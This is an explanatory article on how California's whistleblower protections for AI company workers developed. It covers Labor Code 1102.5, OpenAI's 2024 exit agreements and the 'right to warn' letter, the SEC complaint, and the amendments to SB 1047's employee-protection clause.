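# How California's AI whistleblower protections changed from SB 1047 to SB 53

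## How whistleblower protection worked in California before the AI bills

A whistleblower clause bars an employer from silencing or punishing workers who report certain matters. California has had a general one for decades, in section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. In 2024 and 2025, the state legislature considered two bills with clauses specifically for companies that build frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess very expensive models for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described an early form of SB 53 as a slimmed-down version of the vetoed bill. SB 53 became law on September 29,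 2025. It protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

Whistleblower clauses can be compared on five points: which employers they bind, which workers can rely on them, what subjects those workers can report, who can receive the report, and what a worker can recover if the employer retaliates. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses similar categories, namely personal scope, material scope, channels and remedies. A clause has to meet a worker's needs on all five points. Even one that binds every employer in the state doesn't protect a worker whose report concerns a subject it leaves out, which was roughly the position of AI workers in early 2024.

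### Labor Code section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 binds almost every private and public employer in California, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, by the employment lawyers at Work Lawyers. It also protects employees who have reported nothing if their employer suspects that they have reported or are about to, or if a family member has reported. It generally doesn't cover independent contractors, unless they are legally employees whom the company has misclassified. If an AI company pays outside specialists to test a model, the law therefore leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

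In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the section protects a report only when the person making it has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The violation can fall under any field of law, and examples include unpaid overtime, fraudulent medical billing, illegal dumping and securities fraud. The report stays protected even if a court later finds that nobody broke the law, as long as the employee's belief was objectively reasonable. The employee's motive does not matter. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something unlawful.

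The section protects reports to public agencies, including the police, and testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry. It also protects reports inside the company, either to the employee's superiors or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, though it has explicitly protected these internal reports only since January 1, 2014. It does not cover reports to journalists, outside researchers or the general public, so this section does not protect an engineer who reports even a clear crime to a newspaper.

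An employer may not adopt or enforce any rule or policy that prevents a protected disclosure, or retaliate against an employee for making one. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. According to Work Lawyers, it also includes less obvious measures, such as an undesirable transfer, a suddenly hostile performance review or exclusion from meetings.

An employee who sues can win reinstatement, lost pay, damages for emotional distress and, where the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud, punitive damages. The employer may also have to pay the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1103* also classifies a violation as a misdemeanor, with a maximum fine of $5,000 for a corporation. A large technology company could easily absorb the penalty and the fine, but the damages and the rules of proof might concern it more.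 The employee has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, even a minor one. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Some courts used a tougher test borrowed from discrimination cases until the California Supreme Court settled the matter in employees' favor in 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*.

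The state's utility regulator warned in *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, a guide archived in January 2019, that a whistleblower who sues might have to spend their own time and money on a lawyer. Legislation passed in 2020 lets employees who win recover their attorney's fees. The law firm Seyfarth wrote in *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) that this change made section 1102.5 "more potent yet". Employees who lose still have to pay their own lawyer, unless the lawyer took the case on contingency.

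Section 1102.5 has an exception that matters more in AI than in most industries. The section does not apply to employers' rules that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who break those rules. (It makes the same exception for lawyer-client and physician-patient confidences.) A company could plausibly claim as trade secrets much of what an AI researcher would need to show an outsider, such as training methods or unpublished test results. The exception's short wording does not settle how far a court would let an employer push that argument against someone reporting a real violation, and an employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled on the question.

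Section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General to run a whistleblower hotline and to refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. During the initial review, the office must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. The hotline takes reports on one subject that section 1102.5 does not name, which is a company's violation of its "fiduciary responsibility" to its shareholders, investors or employees (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.7*). Section 1102.7 does not itself ban retaliation, at least in the provisions that concern the caller, so a caller whose employer finds out and retaliates must rely on section 1102.5.

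### Dangerous but lawful conduct

Suppose that in early 2024 an engineer worked for an AI company whose safety policy required it to test, before release, whether each new model could help people make biological weapons. To beat a competitor, managers released a model with the tests half finished. The company fired the engineer for reporting this to the Attorney General.

The engineer's claim under section 1102.5 fails because no statute required the tests. The company broke only its own rule, and the section covers only rules that are "local, state, or federal". The section does protect employees who reasonably but mistakenly believe that someone broke the law, but that would not help an engineer who knew that no law governed the release. Most of the section otherwise fits the case, since the company is an employer, the engineer is an employee, and the Attorney General is a government agency.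 The remedies would also be worth having.

A lawyer could argue that the engineer had reported illegal deception. If the company had told customers or investors that it always ran the tests, the release might have made that statement deceptive, and deceiving customers or investors can be illegal. This argument could work, but it depends on the company having made the promise publicly, not just in an internal policy, and on the engineer having had some such violation in mind when making the report. Workplace safety law might also offer protection. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's model notice that employers can post for their staff, includes reports of unsafe conditions among protected disclosures, but only for employee safety or health in the employee's own job or workplace. That limit makes the argument harder to use here, because a badly tested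 model mostly endangers people outside the workplace.

This gap is narrower in older industries because regulations already cover many of their dangers. A worker who reports a dangerous practice at a chemical plant will usually be reporting a breach of some regulation as well. The three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) made this argument in a letter that appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They wrote that AI was "a nearly unregulated industry", so dangerous behavior there might not be illegal, and workers who reported it would lack the protection that workers elsewhere have. The governor's expert working group later made a similar point. The sponsors were advocating for their bill, and the analysis contains no reply from an employer because the committee had received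 no timely opposition. However, the wording of section 1102.5 supports the sponsors on this point.

Limiting protection to reports of illegal conduct has an advantage, because employers and workers can rely on a test already written into law. Without that limit, a court would have to decide which of the many disagreements inside a company about acceptable risk deserve protection, and an employee who had simply lost an argument over a launch date could present it as a safety disclosure. A law that protects reports of lawful but dangerous conduct therefore has to define the danger by how many deaths or how much damage it involves, how the harm is caused, and how likely it is. These definitions take up a good deal of the text in Wiener's bills, and small changes in them alter who is protected.

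A legislature can also extend whistleblower protection by regulating the conduct, without amending the whistleblower law. Once a statute requires a developer to follow its published safety policy, an engineer who reports a breach of that policy is disclosing a violation of law, so section 1102.5 applies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, existing protections apply to any employee who reports a breach of SB 53's safety duties, because those duties are now California law. The whistleblower clause of an AI bill is therefore only part of the protection the bill creates, and cutting the bill's other duties can reduce what workers may safely report even if the clause stays the same.

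### Nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements

Employers can keep workers quiet through contracts as well as retaliation. A nondisclosure agreement requires a worker to keep certain company information confidential, while a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism of the company, which can include remarks that are true and reveal no secret. Employers commonly ask for a nondisclosure agreement at hiring and for either or both when someone leaves, often in exchange for severance pay or another benefit. Both have ordinary uses. For example, a company would struggle to show its engineers unreleased products without some promise of confidentiality.

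The sponsors of SB 53 wrote that companies in general use agreements so broad that they often limit "nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law". They offered no survey to show how common this was at AI companies, though OpenAI's exit agreements were by then a well-known example. Section 1102.5 stops an employer from enforcing a policy of silence about the subjects the law protects. If the sponsors' description is right, the agreements often cover nearly everything else, so the engineer who reports the half-finished tests risks a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

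Section 1102.5 is less clear about people who have already left a company, because it is written around employees and their employers. It bars a later employer from punishing someone for having reported a previous one, but it does not directly address a company that holds a former employee to a promise made when leaving. A departing researcher would have needed a lawyer to find out whether such a promise was enforceable, and many people in that position will keep quiet instead.

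### How a California bill changes on its way to becoming law

Whether a new clause fills these gaps depends on its exact wording, which can change many times in a year. Each time a house of the legislature amends a bill, a new dated version, called a print, appears. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve prints for SB 1047 between February 7 and September 3, 2024: the bill as introduced, ten amended versions, and the final version sent to the governor. Comparing prints shows when a phrase was added or removed, but not who wanted the change.

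Some changes to a bill come from its author, the legislator who introduced it. The California State Assembly's *Glossary* defines author's amendments as ones that the author submits and the chair of the relevant committee signs, after which the house can adopt them without a committee hearing. A bill can acquire entirely new contents this way with little public discussion. Other changes come from policy committees, which examine a bill's merits. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis that explains how the bill would change current law and often lists supporters and opponents. Some analyses also give the committee's own proposed amendments and the reasons for them, which makes these analyses the best public evidence of why a clause changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) did this, and also recorded what Wiener had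 promised to keep working on.

Bills that cost the state money then go to an appropriations committee. If the cost reaches a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly), the committee generally places the bill on its suspense file, which the California Budget & Policy Center calls a "holding pen" in *How California Policies Are Made*. Twice a year the committee announces its decisions on hundreds of these bills in rapid succession. Some advance, often with amendments, and the rest go no further that year. Chairs typically give no public explanation. The Senate's committee put SB 1047 on the file on May 6, 2024, by a vote of 7 to 0, and set a hearing for May 16, the date on one of the bill's twelve prints.

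A bill that passes one house goes through the whole process again in the other. If the second house amends it, the first must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. This gives the second house a lot of influence late in the year, when the first has little time to do more than accept or reject the changes. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. The Assembly amended the bill heavily and returned it in September, when the Senate concurred by 29 to 8.

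The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens. When a bill becomes law, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter number (SB 53 is Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025), and it usually takes effect the following January 1. A vetoed bill changes nothing in the codes, and an author who wants to try again has to introduce a new bill, as Wiener did on January 7, 2025.

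## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter, May to July 2024

In May 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, the news site Vox revealed the exit terms at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. To keep shares they had already earned, departing staff had to promise never to criticize the company. Six days before the report, a former researcher had confirmed on an internet forum that he had refused those terms.

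The researcher was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, and told his team in an email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. The exit paperwork contained a non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he had 60 days to sign or lose his vested equity, the stake he had already earned. He valued it at about $1.7 million and wrote on the forum LessWrong that it was roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He refused to sign because he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future".

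Although he refused to sign the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He could give his opinion of OpenAI but not reveal what he had seen there.

Section 1102.5 would probably not have helped him much either, as one of his complaints shows. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said the board then did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman denied at the time that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. But even on Kokotajlo's account, Microsoft had skipped the companies' own review, which no statute required.

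### The exit documents

In her first report for Vox, on May 17, Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company "for the rest of their lives". Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Because of the secrecy term, those who signed could not warn colleagues still at the company about the agreement.

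Piper's second report, on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of company documents. In a separation letter, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative refused. OpenAI warned another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, by email that not signing "could impact your equity".

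Most people signed. One person hired a lawyer instead and received new documents, in which OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his equity but said he would be ineligible for future tender offers. These were occasional share sales organized by the company. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so staff could generally sell them only at these sales. An employee who was excluded would still own the shares but might never be able to sell them. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

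Some of this was probably unlawful. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and other former employees for free, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, so a company cannot withhold them to extract a new promise. Lessig was speaking as an advocate, but his reading is plausible. Still, few people with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake would want to test the question in court.

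### OpenAI's retreat

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on May 18. He posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, but "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

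The documents made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day threat, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked how that fitted with Altman's statement. His signature proves that he approved the terms, but not that he had read them. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a declaration filed with a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

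OpenAI changed its policy within a week of the first report. It promised to take non-disparagement clauses out of its standard exit paperwork, and on May 23 it wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to disparage the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. (In a mutual agreement the company also promises not to criticize the employee.)

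Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* collected accounts from former staff of problems with the release. In some emails, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was released from the non-disparagement clause but not from the duty to keep that clause secret, so he had to ask permission before telling anyone about his release. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organization METR, noted that her agreement could be changed only in a document that both sides signed, so she was unsure what effect an email had. Piper was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with all told her they had been released from it.

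OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that "we don't expect that to change". But CNBC reported that in at least two offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

Barnes also pointed out that a confidentiality agreement already covers criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism based on public information. Dropping the clause therefore let former staff criticize OpenAI using public information, but they still could not share evidence from inside the company, which is mostly what a regulator would want.

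Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that his company had also routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and had been removing them since June 1, 2024. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, an important difference from OpenAI's terms, and that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it. Another user objected in a reply that Anthropic's agreements had clearly forbidden staff to mention the clauses, and McCandlish did not deny that some agreements had been confidential. Both companies had changed their practice by choice, and neither they nor any competitor had a new legal duty to follow the new practice.

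### The letter of June 4

On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. Five of them, all former employees, signed by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four current employees and two former, signed anonymously. The two signatories from outside OpenAI were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

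Nanda was the only current employee of the companies to sign by name, and he said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the demands were not just about OpenAI. Kokotajlo told the Times that the current OpenAI employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, even though the company had renounced its exit terms two weeks earlier.

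The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to tell governments about it. They said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking to anyone except the company. They wrote that existing whistleblower protections did not solve this because such laws "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Section 1102.5 does focus on illegal activity.

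According to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), Saunders said that the letter's demands grew out of the nondisclosure agreements and OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz summarized, he wrote a memo warning that the company was guarding its models and methods poorly against foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. The personnel department gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers, but he said the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. If his account is accurate, it shows how narrow section 1102.5's protection for internal reports is, since weak security often breaks no law.

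The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over "risk-related concerns", and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" seems to cover a ban on selling shares as well as their cancellation. By then OpenAI had promised former staff most of this, but had not guaranteed that they could take part in future tender offers.

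The second principle called for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. OpenAI had already opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April. However, according to OpenAI (2026), the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some matters may reach a board committee. A worker who distrusts management gains little from such a hotline. The signatories wanted reports to reach people the company did not employ.

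Under the third principle, a company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let current and former staff raise concerns about its technology with the same recipients and the public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. For example, an engineer could have told a newspaper that a model seemed unsafe, but could not have disclosed the training method.

Under the fourth principle, the most contentious, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they said, employees should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". This gave companies a reason to build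 the reporting system described in the second principle, because doing so could protect their confidential information.

The principles went well beyond section 1102.5. They explicitly covered former employees, dropped the requirement of a suspected legal violation, and added independent organizations and, in some cases, the public to the list of recipients. But they left "risk-related" undefined and offered workers no remedy if a company broke its word. Both omissions make sense because the signatories were proposing voluntary commitments for companies, and they asked nothing of legislators in the letter. Kokotajlo and his group did tell the Times that they wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry, and Lessig said that month that he was considering every way to secure his clients' freedom to speak, "including legislation, or litigation". Anyone turning the principles into a statute would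 have to define which risks it covered and what remedies a wronged employee would have.

### The companies' replies and the case for confidentiality

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the principles. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She also cited the hotline. Google declined to comment.

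Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, replied to the signatories at greater length on social media. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but called the demand about confidential information "obviously crazy". He argued that confidential material from a leading AI laboratory could be dangerous in itself, and that the letter would in effect let safety staff publish it on their own judgment. He also wrote that laboratories had long tolerated employees who talked openly about catastrophic risk, on the one condition that they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers stopped honoring that condition, he feared, product teams would stop inviting them to the meetings where they could do some good.

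Amanda Askell of Anthropic doubted this last point, based on her own experience. Her colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But her example concerns objections she raised inside the company, while Achiam was worried about people who take confidential material outside it.

Achiam exaggerated when he said the letter gave staff "carte blanche", since the signatories had set out steps to try in order. But they did not specify who would decide whether a company's process was adequate or had failed, and if each employee decides alone, much of Achiam's objection holds. Mowshowitz, who sympathized with the signatories, came to a similar view. He thought companies should accept the first three principles, though he doubted they would manage an open culture. He thought the fourth, as written, would do more harm than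 good, and preferred that in a rare emergency an employee break the rules and accept the consequences. He also wanted a regulator who could receive confidential information without publishing it. That would address much of the security concern, but only if the law protected people who went to the regulator about dangers that broke no law.

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave a practical reason for wanting more than a hotline. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for testing models for severe risks, was thorough, but he saw no good way for the public to tell whether the company was following it. A team with too little time to test properly could complain only to the company that had set the schedule. Hilton credited OpenAI with withdrawing a term that threatened the vested equity of employees fired for breaching confidentiality, but noted that the company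 could still fire and sue them.

In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal rules on such complaints, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). The policy covers, among other subjects, violations of "laws, regulation, or company policies" on the safe development, testing or use of AI, and so includes breaches of the company's own rules, which section 1102.5 does not cover. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cautions that the policy's ban on retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. In January 2026 OpenAI wrote that it still distinguished between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets. It said that because its technology affects national security, confidentiality agreements still forbade current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

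### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices American financial markets. Their lawyers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on July 1. The letter became public on July 13, when the Washington Post reported on a copy from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

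The complaint concerned the wording of OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
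- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret the agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, to make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, and to fine it for each improper agreement. They kept the complaint confidential, so outsiders cannot check all the allegations against the contracts.

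The legal theory was strong. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, and according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), such rules cover private companies as well as listed ones. Legal Dive explained that the SEC can treat an agreement's wording as a violation even if the company never enforces it. OpenAI's assurance that it had never taken anyone's equity therefore did not rebut the complaint. In 2023 the SEC had fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over confidentiality terms that had no exception for whistleblowers, a thousand times the maximum civil penalty for one violation of section 1102.5.

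OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint, and AIWI found no public record of whether the agency acted on it. The SEC has continued to enforce the rule against other companies. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements in which departing staff gave up whistleblower rewards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Those terms resemble one of the allegations against OpenAI.

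Five senators wrote to Altman in July about OpenAI's safety commitments and employee agreements. In an August 1 letter, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had granted it.

The SEC rule, however, has much the same gap as section 1102.5 for someone worried about a dangerous model, because it protects only communication about possible violations of securities law. The whistleblowers' lawyers tried to address this by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told federal agencies to help reduce the technology's risks. But the order did not make a rushed safety test securities fraud. On July 12, the day before its report on the complaint, the Post had described employees' concerns that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o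 model to meet a May launch date. In a statement quoted in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. For the SEC rule to cover a complaint about those tests, an employee would have needed some reason to think that the company had also misled its investors.

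## The employee-protection section of SB 1047, February to August 2024

SB 1047 had contained a whistleblower section for 100 days when Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements on May 17, 2024. The OpenAI episode very likely helped to widen the section but did not create it. Over the summer, legislators extended the section to severe dangers even when no law was broken, which the "right to warn" signatories had said existing protections did not cover.

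Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, presented the bill as a set of safety standards for "the largest and most powerful AI systems". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), called these "covered models". The term at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million, plus some expensive modified versions of them. The bill required a developer to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol before training it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if that risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from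 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. Developers would have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026 and had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. The bill also planned a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute.

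The safety duties were in a proposed section 22603 of the Business and Professions Code, and the whistleblower clause was in section 22607. At first, the clause protected workers only when they reported breaches of section 22603, so any change to the duties also changed what they could safely report.

### The section before the OpenAI reports

The February 7 version of *SB 1047* barred developers from stopping employees from giving information to the Attorney General, or retaliating against them for doing so, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the information indicated a breach of section 22603. Developers had to give everyone working on covered models clear notice of these rights. The Attorney General could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest.

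Both prohibitions began with "Pursuant to" and a reference to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. They added little to that section, which already covered reports of a statutory breach to a public agency. Most of the new protection came from the bill's safety duties. The February version generally required a developer to implement its safety protocol as written, so if the protocol included biological weapons tests, the engineer the company fired over the half-finished tests would have been reporting a violation of law.

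A developer could, however, avoid most of these duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training, which meant certifying that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had hazardous capabilities. An engineer at that company would then have had to argue that the determination was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that a test was never finished.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, summarizes the clause in the March 20 version of the bill much as it stood in February. The summary mentions no process for reporting concerns inside the company. This omission is weak evidence that the bill lacked one, because an Assembly committee used almost the same summary in June, when the bill certainly included such a process.

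The April 16 print of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) required developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. An employee could use it to report a breach of section 22603, or false or materially misleading statements about the company's safety protocol. The employee needed only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The developer had to update the employee monthly on its response, and to share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest.

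The April version also widened the definition of "employee" for the whole section to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess, manage or address a covered model's hazardous capabilities. This extended the section's protections to outside testers, whom section 1102.5 generally does not cover.

Both additions probably first appeared in that print. California prints show deleted words beside their replacements, and in this one the sentence on remedies changes from "this section" to "subdivisions (a) and (b)". The drafters would have needed that edit only if they were adding new subdivisions that those remedies did not cover.

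The California Legislature's print of June 5, the day after the "right to warn" letter, has the same clause word for word. The two prints in between, dated April 30 and May 16, almost certainly had it too. The Senate therefore passed the bill in May, 32 to 1, with a whistleblower clause that its drafters had settled in April. The letter's second principle, an anonymous channel for raising concerns, resembles the bill's internal process, but that process was in the bill seven weeks before the letter. The signatories also wanted the channel to reach regulators and an independent organization, which the bill did not offer.

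The clause came to bind fewer companies during the spring because the definition of a covered model narrowed. In March, a model qualified if it used more than 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform about as well as models that did. By June 5, it also had to cost more than $100 million to train. The cost threshold was a concession to startups, and it removed some of their workers from the clause's protection without changing the clause itself.

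### The summer amendments

The first sign of a wider clause appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Wiener had agreed to keep working with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on "expanding whistleblower protections". The analysis contains no new wording, and its summary of the bill still describes reports to the Attorney General about breaches of the safety duties.

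One of the privacy committee's own amendments helped whistleblowers, though the committee made it for other reasons. It abolished the "limited duty exemption", the bill's new name for the positive safety determination. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers needed to certify a model's safety before training it but could not test it until afterward, and the committee saw little sense in exempting any model of that size. Without the exemption, every developer of a covered model would need a safety protocol, and workers at all of them could report a failure to follow it.

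The Assembly Judiciary Committee met on July 2. Its chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side of a bill two main witnesses, with about two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript of the meeting, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). That left little time to discuss a single section of a long bill, and committees generally negotiate a section's wording outside the hearing room. The next version of SB 1047 is dated July 3.

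By August 12, when The Markup published *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the bill also let employees report to the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labor standards agency. It let them report any AI model capable of causing critical harm and barred employers from blocking disclosure of related information. LegiScan lists no print between July 3 and August 19, so these three changes were in the bill by July 3. Other differences between the June 5 print and the final text could date from July or August.

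| | February 7 | April 16 to June 5 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers bound | Developers of covered models | Developers of covered models | Developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors |
| Workers protected | Employees | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on hazardous capabilities | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm |
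| What they can report | Breaches of section 22603 | Breaches of section 22603 | Breaches of section 22603, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model |
| Outside recipients | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| Internal process | None | Anonymous | Anonymous, and open to contractors' staff |
| Maximum penalty for a first act of retaliation | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor | The same in April; 10% of the cost of computing power by June 5 | $10,000, or 10% of the cost of computing power if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

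### Dangers that broke no law

The most important addition protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The model did not have to be a covered model, but the employer had to be a developer of one, or a contractor or subcontractor of such a developer. The clause therefore still excluded companies that trained only smaller models.

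The final wording covered much more than the February version. A developer might write a weak safety protocol and follow it exactly, or build a small model that turned out to be unusually good at designing pathogens. An employee who reported either under the February wording would have had to identify a breach of section 22603. The final wording let the employee report the danger itself without identifying a breach.

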